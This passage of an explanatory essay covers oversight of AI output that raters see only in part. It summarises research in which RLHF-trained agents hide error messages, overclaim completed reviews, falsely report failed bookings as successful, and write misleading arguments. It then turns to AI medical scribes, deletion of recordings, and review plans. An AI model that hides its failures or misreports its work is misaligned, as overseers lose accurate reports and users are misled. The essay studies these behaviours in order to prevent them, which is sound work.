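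*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* instead proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality, telling it each time how good the evaluator is, and then asking it to answer as if for an ideal one. Developers would hope that the model learns how answers should change as oversight improves and continues the trend beyond anything in its training. Friedl and colleagues' argument implies that feedback alone can't guarantee this, because a model could fit every level of oversight it had seen and still extend the pattern wrongly.

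Testing any of these methods requires cases where someone knows the measurements are false. Friedl and colleagues cite a 2023 benchmark by Roger and others for detecting *measurement tampering*, in which an AI makes the measurements look good without achieving the result they are supposed to measure. They call for more such benchmarks and for test models with deliberately hidden knowledge.

Even a perfectly faithful report on how an AI produced its output would be limited to what reached the AI. Producing the report would also require the model's internal signals, which software normally discards once it has written the output. If the clinic has deleted the audio, nobody can recreate those signals by running the speech recogniser again. An AI scribe could instead score its uncertainty about each phrase while it still has the audio and save the scores with the note. A pharmacist who later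 saw that the recogniser had little evidence for a drug's name would have a reason to call the clinician.

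## Training a model on judgments made from a partial view

A reviewer who wrongly approves a note leaves one error in one patient's record. Training a model on such approvals can spread the damage much further, because RLHF rewards whatever looks good to the raters, even when they saw only part of what the model did.

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out mathematically what RLHF teaches a model under these conditions. Their main example is an AI agent that installs software by typing commands. It first installs the driver for a graphics card, then may try to install CUDA, a set of tools for running programs on the card. The rater sees only a log of the commands' output, and the agent can keep error messages out of the log by adding a short instruction to a command. If the log shows only that the driver installed, the rater can't tell whether the agent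 stopped there or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error.

### How training comes to reward appearances

The analysis uses three quantities:

- G(s) is the *true return*, the total value to the rater of a history s, meaning everything that happened.
- o is what the rater observed of that history.
- B(s | o) is the probability the rater gives to history s after observing o. The full table of these probabilities is the rater's *belief matrix*.

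The rater can't see s, so they judge an output by averaging over the histories they think possible:

perceived return of o = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

When the rater compares two outputs, o and o′, the chance that they prefer o is:

1 / (1 + e^(−β × (perceived return of o − perceived return of o′)))

Here β measures how consistently the rater picks the output that seems better. If β is 1 and one output seems better by two points, the rater picks it about 88% of the time.

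Ordinary RLHF treats each choice as a judgment of what actually happened. It fits a scoring rule to the choices, but the choices depend only on perceived returns. With enough comparisons, the rule therefore matches the perceived return exactly, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour scores highest. Training then favours the behaviour that looks best on average, even if the raters are honest and consistent. Lang and colleagues show that the same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular alternative that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

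### When hiding an error pays

In the CUDA example, the driver is worth 1 point and a working CUDA installation is worth 10. A failed installation subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts another r points. Let h be the probability the rater assigns to a hidden failure when only the driver appears in the log.

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True return | What the log shows | Perceived return |
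|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | Driver only | 1 − h(5 + r) |
| Installs CUDA successfully | 11 | Driver and CUDA | 11 |
| Fails to install CUDA and leaves the error visible | −4 | Driver and an error | −4 |
| Fails to install CUDA and hides the error | −4 − r | Driver only | 1 − h(5 + r) |

Stopping and hiding a failure produce the same log, so they have the same perceived return, which is the rater's average of the two:

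(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

Discarding error messages makes no difference to a successful installation. It therefore pays, compared with an ordinary attempt, when a hidden failure looks better than a visible one:

1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which means h < 5 / (5 + r)

If r is 1, hiding errors earns the agent more reward unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a failure was hidden when the log shows only the driver. If r is 5, the threshold falls to 50%. When Lang and colleagues trained agents on this example with different values of h and r, the agents' behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

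Greater suspicion also has a drawback. The next table gives the average return of three behaviours when r = 1, for two combinations of rater and task.

| Behaviour after installing the driver | True return, 50% chance of success, h = 50% | Perceived return | True return, 10% chance of success, h = 90% | Perceived return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, leave errors visible | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
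| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

If an attempt has an even chance of success and the rater is fairly trusting, the agent should make an honest attempt, but training selects an agent that hides errors. If the chance of success is only 10%, the agent should stop. But a very suspicious rater would take the resulting short log as a sign of a cover-up, so training selects an agent that goes ahead anyway and lets the rater see everything.

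Stopping is the best choice whenever the chance of success is below one in three. But if success is possible at all, ordinary RLHF will not train the agent to stop, however suspicious the reviewer is. An agent that tries and hides its errors produces either a visible success or the same log as an agent that stopped, so on average it always looks better to the reviewer.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

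Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these are the only two kinds of failure possible. They define a history's *overestimation error* as the amount by which its perceived return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which the true return exceeds the perceived return, or zero if it doesn't. They then compare the trained behaviour with the truly best behaviour.

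- *Deceptive inflation* means that the trained behaviour has a higher average overestimation error and a higher perceived return.
- *Overjustification* means that it has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true return.

Hiding the CUDA error is deceptive inflation. The hopeless attempt is overjustification, because the agent avoids unfair suspicion but does worse work. Neither definition requires the model to intend anything. Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting detailing last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but no time remains to plan the next step.

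The theorem has three conditions. What happened must fully determine what the rater sees. The trained behaviour must maximise perceived return but not true return. The behaviour it is compared with must maximise true return but not perceived return. Under these conditions, the trained behaviour must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof is short. For any behaviour, on average:

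perceived return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error

The trained behaviour has a higher perceived return and a lower true return than the best behaviour, so the difference between perceived and true return is larger for it. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so the trained behaviour must have higher overestimation or lower underestimation.

The theorem doesn't show how large the error will be, and it doesn't apply if some behaviour is best and also looks best. It also treats the rater's beliefs as fixed. A rater who knew exactly how the model behaved and reasoned perfectly about the results would give correct feedback on average, even without seeing anything. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, but it suggests that raters who know a model's habits will be harder to fool than newcomers.

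Real raters don't calculate expected returns as the model assumes. Lang and colleagues think this assumption is generous to RLHF and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice.

### What knowing the rater's beliefs can fix

Part of the problem is treating raters as if they had seen everything. If the developer knew the belief matrix, the software could look for a true return that explains the raters' choices given what they believed.

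This doesn't always give a unique answer. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so no comparison can separate the two cases. Suppose the rater thinks both are equally likely. Their choices then fit a value of 10 points for each kind of success, but they fit equally well with 0 points for an ordinary success and 20 for one with errors turned off. A model trained on the second pair of values would learn to hide errors. Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the set of changes to the return that would leave all the rater's choices the same.

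Sometimes the software can resolve the ambiguity. In a companion example, the agent installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log, while a failed one appears there. A log showing only Python could therefore mean that NumPy installed or that the agent stopped after Python. The software can learn the value of stopping from other comparisons, then use it to work out the value of a silent success.

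The researchers tried both examples with two settings each, using a simulated rater whose beliefs they gave to the training software.

| Example | Rater's belief about the short log | Ordinary RLHF learned to | With the beliefs built in, the agent learned to |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success | 50% that it hides a failure | Hide errors | Hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success | 90% that it hides a failure | Make a hopeless attempt | Stop (the best choice) |
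| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 90% that NumPy installed | Stop and let the rater assume success | Install NumPy normally (the best choice) |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success | 10% that NumPy installed | Fill the log with detail to prove success | Install NumPy normally (the best choice) |

Modelling the rater's beliefs recovered the best behaviour in three of the four settings. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck, because the ambiguity remained there too. Only the two NumPy results follow from the theory. When there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return, which matters because no developer will know those beliefs exactly.

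A real rater also doesn't assign probabilities to every possible history of a long task. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest modelling the rater's beliefs about a few important features instead. They illustrate the idea with a 2017 experiment by Amodei and others, in which people judged videos of a simulated robot hand to train it to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but seemed to be holding it. Raters approved these attempts, and so rewarded the wrong movement.

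Suppose a rater scores these videos only on whether the hand has the ball, and gives 8 points to one where they believe there is an 80% chance that it does. A real grasp must then be worth 10 points to that rater. The simulator's data show that the hand missed, so the developer can give this attempt 0 points and real grasps 10.

The method can separate the values of different features only if raters' beliefs about them vary enough. If raters always believed that a ball was both gripped and lifted, or neither, it would be impossible to tell from their scores how much each was worth. Lang and Forré also propose building the belief model from the internal representations of large AI models, so that nobody has to list the features by hand. The belief model would only need to be rich enough to include the way the rater actually sees the task. This work is entirely theoretical. Any project could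 try a simpler step now, which is to ask raters what they think happened before they score it.

### When raters could not see what happened

The robot hand is a case of missing access because the raters needed a view from another angle, not more time with the video.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a chatbot with the same kind of advantage, because users could not see its tool calls. When the chatbot tried to make a booking, such as a flight, the tool returned an error. Training on user feedback led the chatbot to report that the booking had succeeded or, in some cases, to try to steer the user away from booking. This is very close to the CUDA example, but with a false statement in place of a discarded message.

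Lang and Forré cite another case, from a 2024 experiment by Cloud and others. A simulated overseer could not tell whether an agent had reached a diamond, which was good, or a ghost, which was bad, and the agent learned to approach the ghost.

### When raters ran out of time

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied raters who had the evidence but little time. They trained one small model to answer questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged the answers had three minutes and access to the story. The 10 students who judged the programs had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests.

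| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval after RLHF | Raters' overall error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

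The models became barely more accurate after RLHF, so nearly all the extra approval was undeserved. Raters were trying at least as hard as before, since they still used the full three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the programs.

The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. They invented more convincing statistics and picked passages from the story that seemed to support their answers. Their programs were harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, and some wrong programs passed every test a rater wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the program the model had written before RLHF.

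Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, gave a different explanation for the results on stories. The reward model was never given the stories, and scored each argument using only the question, the two answers and the argument itself. The model in training was given only the opening of each story, which for 86% to 88% of the questions did not contain enough information to find the answer. It therefore could not learn to answer those questions correctly, and the reward model could not have recognised a correct answer, but the model in training could still learn to write arguments that sounded right.

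In a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen's team said they intentionally withheld the story from the reward model to represent people who don't have time to check a long article. But the people in the study, though short of time, could still look up a quotation in three minutes, while the reward model had no access to the story at all.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both the reward model and the language model the full story. They also used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, though their appendix gives 36% to 70% for what appears to be the same experiment. When they removed the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The lack of access to the story therefore explains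 much of the lost accuracy, but the older model or the lack of reasoning must also have contributed to the original decline.

The critics tested only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. The programming result is better evidence that lack of time causes trouble, because those raters could run the code. But the software truncated about a third of the programming problems before they reached the model, and the reward came from two easy tests. The critics accept that RLHF can teach models to mislead people, but they dispute how strongly this study shows that it would happen in a well-run project.

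### Claims of work the model did not do

People increasingly give AI agents long tasks and read only the final message. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) measured how often that message misrepresents the work. The researchers asked 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a billing service. Every set was small enough for the model to read in full. They then checked each claim against a record of every tool the agent had used.

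A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 52.8% of those runs, the agent falsely claimed a complete review. In another 27.5% it didn't disclose the gap, and in only about one in five did it admit the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything.

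The problem differed between models. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it claimed complete coverage in 59% of its incomplete runs. Grok-4.6 made that claim in only 9.8% of its incomplete runs but said nothing about the gap in 65.9%. A reviewer who looked only for false statements would have thought Grok was much more honest than Claude.

Smyth and colleagues cite several other reports of the same behaviour, including a 2025 investigation by Chowdhury and others that found a model claiming to have taken actions it never took. A 2026 study of 20,574 coding sessions by Tang and others found that inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems the company found in coding work.

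These users lack access if the product hides the agent's actions, and they lack time if it keeps a long log that nobody opens. Smyth and colleagues could settle every case because they had the complete record and software to search it.

These findings fit the theory of Lang and colleagues, but they don't show that training on partial views caused the false claims, because the software around the model can also cause them. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined wrong answers from 13 models and found fabricated tool use in 0% to 42.5% of them, depending on the model. Among the commercial models, 469 of these runs contained no tool call. In 462, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in the same response, and the test software accepted the answer before running the tool. One model, Qwen2.5-14B, called tools in 61% of runs with this software and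 93.5% with another interface. A developer who finds such claims should check for software faults like this one before blaming the raters.

### Showing raters what the model did

Labelling projects can reduce the problem by giving raters the evidence that the model had. The best evidence comes from the repeated training by Chandna and colleagues, where accuracy stayed near chance without the full stories and reached 72% with them. They gave the stories back to both the reward model and the model in training, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the gain came from better judging.

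For agents, the equivalent is a record of commands and tool results. Separate software should make this record, because the agent in the CUDA example could control what went into the log. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 experiment by Denison and others in which a language model made an unfinished checklist look complete by altering a file without the simulated evaluator's knowledge.

Even with access to the raw log, raters may not have time to read thousands of lines. It would be better to show them a short comparison, such as "claims to have reviewed 40 files; opened 31". Smyth and colleagues gave their LLM judge a list of this kind. Always providing a record should also discourage overjustification, since an agent gains less by filling its answer with proof that it did the work.

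The instructions to raters should list the kinds of claims to look for. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) offers two useful categories. *False success* is an unsupported claim that an action worked, such as "I verified the page" after the browser timed out. *Fabricated detail* is specific content the model had no evidence for, such as a description of a missing attachment.

### Letting raters answer "cannot tell"

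Raters need a "cannot tell" option for the same reason a clinician checking a note needs "unable to confirm". It helps only if raters can use it without penalty.

The programming study by Wen and colleagues shows how easily payment can do that. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9, a wrong one given with full confidence earned $1, and "unsure" earned $2. Someone with no idea could therefore expect this from guessing:

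0.5 × $9 + 0.5 × $1 = $5

Claiming certainty paid two and a half times as much as admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues set the payments this way to discourage raters from choosing "unsure", and they warn readers not to treat the confidence ratings as true probabilities. If "cannot tell" had paid $7, raters would have had reason to give a fully confident verdict only when they were more than 75% sure. Some raters might then choose "cannot tell" to avoid work, which the project could catch by including some outputs that can clearly be judged from the evidence.

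There is no direct evidence that the option improves training, but a related experiment on models is encouraging. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) asked models for exact values that only a tool could supply, then made the tool return something unusable. The instructions that prevented fabrication were the ones that named a state the model could report instead of answering, though people may respond differently.

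The project also has to decide how to handle "cannot tell" answers. In the CUDA example, raters might give that answer for every log that shows only the driver. If the developer dropped those comparisons, training would include no information about such logs, and the model would not be penalized for hiding an error. Someone with the full record should judge at least some of those comparisons.

### Waiting for the outcome

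Sometimes the missing evidence appears later. A customer who can't check a chatbot's claim about a television before buying it can check once the television arrives. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether ratings given at that point produce a more honest model.

Their chatbot could see a table of product features that the customer could not. They trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation and another on ratings given after the customer had learned something about the result. To avoid making people live with bad purchases, they used a language model to simulate the customers and the outcomes. When a customer wanted 8K resolution, which no product had, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two products had it, while the other version said that none did.

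The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one version or the other.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

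The immediate ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would see no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

Delaying ratings until the outcome is known helps here because the chatbot can't improve an outcome by describing it favorably. Liang and colleagues show that even simulated outcomes can work if the simulator ignores the chatbot's claims. But delay helps only if raters eventually learn the fact that the chatbot could hide. If a note wrongly records no family history of stroke, the error may go unnoticed for years, or forever. Waiting suits products, bookings and software that someone will soon use. It slows training, though, so a project might delay only the ratings for which an early judgment is mostly a prediction.

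### Mixing a few full-access labels with many cheap ones

Full records take time to read, and some are confidential, so a project may be able to give reviewers full access for only a small share of its labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied how to divide a budget between good labels, which they assumed cost $1 each, and less accurate ones at 10 cents. They trained a model on the cheap labels first, then on the good ones, and measured its accuracy on questions with two possible answers.

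| Budget | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Buying only cheap labels worked best on a very small budget, a mixture worked best on a medium one, and buying only good labels worked best on a large one. At $257, nine labels in ten were cheap, but the good ones still took about half the money. The dollar amounts depend on the task and the model, so they matter less than the pattern. Larger models needed fewer good labels. On a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with only ten good labels, although its earlier training may have made that test unusually easy.

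Lang and colleagues suggest this kind of mixture as an alternative to modelling raters' beliefs. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because the cheap labels came from a small language model with limited ability rather than from people with a limited view. It also involved training a model to classify answers, not to win approval, so it can't show how many full-access labels would stop a model from learning to hide errors.

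Cheap labels could be less useful than they were in this experiment if raters lack full access. If every rater trusts a log that shows only the driver, thousands more of their labels will repeat the same mistake. Mallen and Belrose also tried using the good labels on the examples the partly trained model was least certain about. This raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at the $257 budget, a difference within the margin of error. Like semantic entropy, this method might not help at all against consistent mistakes. The project should instead divide its full-access labels, as a clinic would divide its checks, between a random sample and outputs where raters could not see an important step.

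## Medical notes after the recording is deleted

Anyone comparing an AI-drafted note with the conversation has to do it before the recording is deleted. In American clinics, that usually happens after a few weeks or months, but sometimes immediately.

*Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (IPCSG, 2025), a page for prostate cancer patients, summarises a made-up consultation from Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan's December 2025 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The patient describes back pain that is "like fire across the side". It hurts to touch, ibuprofen doesn't help, and moving doesn't make it worse. The AI-drafted note says "musculoskeletal back pain" and plans physical therapy. The note leaves out details that might have suggested shingles without a rash. Nothing in it looks wrong, so a physical therapist who reads it a month later has no reason to question it.

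### From the microphone to the signed note

According to Physicians Practice (2026), a visit like this leaves the scribe's vendor with the audio, a temporary transcript, the draft note, and metadata (background data on the patient and the appointment). The table shows what usually happens to each.

| Stage | What exists | Who can usually see it | When it disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the visit | Audio | The vendor | At once under Nabla's default settings, later with other products |
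| Soon after the visit | Transcript, draft note, metadata | The vendor and the clinician | Often once the clinician has signed, or after a fixed period |
| After signing | The signed note | The patient and the clinicians treating them | It stays in the medical record |
| After deletion | The signed note, and perhaps de-identified copies of the audio or transcript | The vendor alone has the copies | The vendor's contract decides |

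Fixed retention periods vary. *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*, a May 2026 New York Times story carried by The Star, reports that UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, while Microsoft says its Dragon Copilot scribe stores them for up to 90 days. Commure's six years of restricted storage is unusually long.

Goodman and Morgan believe that most American institutions, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the note is final. They also report that many institutions never receive the audio from the vendor. Their evidence is informal and comes from conversations with colleagues and discussions in research and legal networks. Hospitals rarely publish their retention policies, so patients can't easily find out which hospitals have no audio.

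Some of the fourteen days also pass before patients can read a note and dispute it. Physicians in the 2016 dictation study took more than four days on average to sign a note.

Deleting the recording doesn't always remove every copy. Some contracts let the vendor keep a copy of the visit, with identifying details removed, to improve its software, and KFF Health News notes that companies may do this without telling the patient. That copy can't help correct the note about back pain, because it no longer has the details that would link it to the patient.

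### The case for deletion

A recording contains much more than a note. It picks up asides that a physician would leave out and remarks about relatives and friends who never agreed to be recorded, as *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out.

Recording can also change what patients say. Gerke and Simon discuss a hypothetical patient who wants to ask whether cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms are causing new symptoms, but doesn't want audio evidence of drug use. An assistant says most patients consent, and the doctor explains that the technology now does the documentation. The patient gives in but never asks the question. A promise of quick deletion might have helped, although this patient objected to being recorded at all.

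American law pushes clinics in the same direction. Gerke and Simon think informed consent law probably doesn't oblige doctors to mention a scribe, but federal and state wiretapping laws may require permission to record. They cite a chiropractor who was convicted under the Federal Wiretap Act. His patients had agreed to recording for medical purposes, but he used the recordings to coach other chiropractors in selling long courses of treatment. A clinic therefore shouldn't assume that permission to record a visit for drafting a note also covers audits or research. According to EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent*, patients have brought class actions against three Californian health systems, Sutter Health, MemorialCare and Sharp HealthCare.

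Stored conversations can also leak. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a hospital where an unapproved transcription tool recorded a meeting about patients in 2024, then automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. Removing names offers limited protection because, as Gerke and Simon warn, people can often re-identify health data by combining it with other datasets. They add that a clinic may also have to alter the patient's voice.

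Goodman and Morgan think the main motive for deleting transcripts is fear of malpractice suits. A hospital that deletes them once notes are final keeps them long enough for editing but not long enough for a patient's lawyer to request them. The danger is that a transcript could contradict the signed note, though it could equally show that the doctor gave the right warning. This danger is still mostly a prediction. Healthcare Dive reported in 2026 that there were no public malpractice cases tied to AI scribes, though such cases can take years to surface.

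### The case for keeping recordings

When a note is wrong, the recording shows why. The speech recogniser may have misheard the patient, the language model may have dropped a detail, or the patient may never have mentioned it. A clinic that knows the cause can complain to the vendor, change how it reviews notes or ask the patient better questions. Without the recording, the clinic knows only that the patient's account differs from the note.

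Goodman and Morgan point out that there is little peer-reviewed evidence from real visits about how often AI-written notes contain errors or whether clinicians catch them. Deleting the transcripts makes that research much harder. They would also like to study whether doctors who interrupt more make more diagnostic errors, and whether people with rare cancers mention subtle symptoms years before diagnosis. A signed note is of little use for either study if it has changed the patient's "like fire" to "musculoskeletal".

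Patients have a third reason to want recordings kept, but keeping them doesn't guarantee that patients can hear them. The American Medical Association's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* describes a dispute over a recording made by DAX, a Microsoft scribe. The clinic argued that the recording was only for administrative purposes and not part of the record that patients are entitled to receive. The association and two state medical groups supported the clinic, comparing recordings to dictation and handwritten notes, and the court agreed. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a recorded visit includes the patient's own account and not just what the doctor chose to say.

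Some patients already make their own recordings, which is common in oncology. Goodman and Morgan argue that as more patients do this, a hospital that deletes its transcripts will have no record of its own to help settle a dispute.

As a compromise, Goodman and Morgan suggest permanently de-identifying transcripts, which would remove many of the legal risks and still allow some research. They also note that the law may protect material used strictly for quality improvement from being demanded in a lawsuit, and that research on identifiable transcripts may need new legislation. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) proposes another compromise, in which audio is kept under restricted access for a short period, either until the clinician has validated the transcript or for a fixed time that allows quality checks. The clinic would then delete the audio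 and keep a transcript with the patient's name replaced by a code.

Their proposal is a policy argument that nobody has tested at scale, but keeping the audio for a short period makes sense. Most objections to recordings apply to storing them for years, and don't justify deleting the audio before anyone has had a chance to check the note. Keeping the transcript after the audio is gone is harder to defend as a safeguard for the individual patient, because nobody will be able to tell which words the recogniser got wrong.

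### How Ontario tested its scribes

Buyers can test a scribe before any patient depends on it. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, did so when it drew up a list of approved products, available to health-care providers since April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario published a review of that process in May 2026.

The agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings of consultations. Vendors ran the recordings through their own software and sent back the notes, and medical professionals from two provincial health organisations assessed them. The evaluators found problems in the notes from all 20 vendors that the agency went on to approve:

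- Nine systems fabricated information or suggested changes to treatment. Some notes recorded referrals or blood tests that nobody had mentioned, or stated that there were "no masses found".
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

Two recordings are too few to estimate how often any one product makes mistakes, and the products have probably changed since. But other tests also found serious problems. The Star describes a test in which five scribes made an average of three potentially serious errors per note on simulated visits. Healthcare Dive cites a study in which graders rated notes from 11 commercial scribes lower than notes by 18 human clinicians on all ten measures of quality.

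The Ontario test may have overstated the products' accuracy. The evaluators could check the notes against the recordings but not how the vendors had made them. Vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but nobody watched them produce the notes, so a vendor could have processed a recording several times and submitted the best result. If half of a product's notes contained a serious error, and the errors varied independently from run to run, a vendor with three attempts would have an 87.5% chance of getting at least one note without a serious error (1 − 0.5³). The auditor doesn't say that any vendor did this.

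The results also had little influence on which products won approval.

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average score of approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
| Accuracy of notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Controls against bias | 10 | 2% | 6 |
| All criteria | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points in total, with no minimum for any single criterion, so it could score zero for accuracy and still win approval.

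The auditor recommended giving accuracy, bias, security and privacy more weight in future purchases and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario rejected the first suggestion, replying that the combined weight of its mandatory and technical criteria was appropriate. This is a poor defence for accuracy, because vendors passed the mandatory stage by attesting that their own systems met the requirements. The agency agreed to set minimum scores, though it cited only security and privacy as reasons. It also agreed to require the results of bias tests.

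Supply Ontario made weaker commitments on two other recommendations. The auditor had found that the software didn't require doctors to confirm they had reviewed a note. Supply Ontario said it would work with vendors on whether future products could require this. It also agreed with the recommendation for mandatory live demonstrations, but promised only to "consider" using them.

### What regulators ask for

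Much of the official guidance relies on clinicians to catch errors that the tests miss. In *Regulating the drafting fiction*, Atiku (2026) compared 74 official documents, 13 of them directly about AI scribes. The table combines some of the paper's findings with the Ontario audit's account of British rules, Gerke and Simon's analysis of American law, and a summary of Australian law in *Traffic Light Coding System for Engaging With AI in Surgery*.

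| Country | Review and safety | Recording and data |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The clinician signs the note and is responsible for it. Software that only transcribes is probably not a medical device under federal law | Health privacy law covers the clinic and usually the vendor. Wiretapping laws may require consent |
| United Kingdom | NHS England wants a safety case and a log of hazards, and tells providers to use only scribes registered as medical devices | NHS England and NHS Scotland expect a data protection assessment before use |
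| Canada | Ontario's privacy commissioner wants clinicians to review AI-written text before it enters the record, and software to flag unreviewed text and block its disclosure | Saskatchewan's checklist asks for written consent, and whether staff can take notes by hand if a patient refuses |
| Australia | The national safety commission says the clinician remains responsible for the accuracy of the summary | Most states and territories require everyone's consent to a recording, even one that the clinic later deletes |

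None of this establishes how long a clinic should keep a recording. Misrai and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Gerke and Simon found no common standard for how vendors handle audio, transcripts and notes. In practice, the length of time depends on the clinic's contract and its own policy.

Atiku mainly criticizes how the guidance handles review. It treats AI-written text as a harmless draft until a clinician approves it, which Atiku calls the "drafting fiction", but gives little detail on how long a proper review takes, what method to use or who pays for the time. This is one researcher's interpretation, but it fits the messaging experiment, in which physicians missed most of the planted errors.

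The guidance also has to account for software changes. Atiku describes a British testing report that found errors in the summaries from every package tested. The report also found that accuracy varied over time as suppliers updated their algorithms, so a clinic can't rely indefinitely on a test it ran before buying.

### A review plan for one clinic

Suppose a clinic records 250 visits a week with an AI scribe whose vendor deletes audio and transcripts after 14 days. One staff member has five hours a week to compare notes with recordings, enough to check about ten visits at half an hour per check. The following plan would suit such a clinic, although nobody has tested it as a whole.

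Before the visit, the clinic asks for separate consent to draft the note and to check its accuracy against the recording. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing* suggests telling patients that the purpose is "documentation only", which may not cover an audit. A patient can agree to drafting but refuse checking, or refuse both and have a clinician write the note. If a patient withdraws consent during the visit, the clinician stops recording, and the clinic needs a rule on whether to delete the part already recorded.

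**Before signing.** The clinician reads the allergies and medicines back while the patient is still in the room, then writes down the diagnosis and the plan before opening the draft. The review should take place the same day and cover these points:

1. Are the medicines, doses and allergies the ones the patient confirmed?
2. Did every examination in the note take place?
3. Do the diagnosis and the plan match what the clinician wrote down?
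4. Does the note keep the details of the main complaint that could change the diagnosis?
5. Did the patient say anything important that is missing?

The fourth question might save the patient with back pain. A clinician who remembers the word "fire" but not the rest can still search the transcript, and a doubtful passage is a reason to play the audio. If the clinician still can't confirm a claim, the note should say so.

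The checker reviews notes within 14 days, before the recordings are deleted. Each Monday, the checker draws ten visits from the previous week: five at random from all visits whose patients agreed to checks, and five at random from visits with a higher risk of harm or error, such as those involving a new medicine, a mental health problem, an interpreter or several people talking. The checker finishes by Friday, when the oldest recording is 11 days old, so the clinic has time to save any recordings it needs.

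The checker listens to the recording and lists the important facts before opening the note, because omissions are easy to miss after reading the note first. Misrai and colleagues recommend allowing a verdict of "insufficient information" for unclear cases and keeping audit results separate from discipline. Clinicians who expect punishment might start tailoring what they say to the recording instead of the patient. After three months, the clinic will have checked 65 random visits. If it has found no serious errors, it can be fairly confident that the serious error rate among patients who agreed to checks is below 5%.

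A clinic that never receives audio can't do any of this and should try to change its contract. If it can't, staff can act out scripted consultations with the scribe running live, compare the notes with the scripts, and repeat this after every major update. This would have closed the loophole in Ontario's test, but it can't show how the scribe performs with the clinic's own patients.

Alaap Shah, a health lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, recommends keeping material the clinician has reviewed separate from drafts and technical logs.

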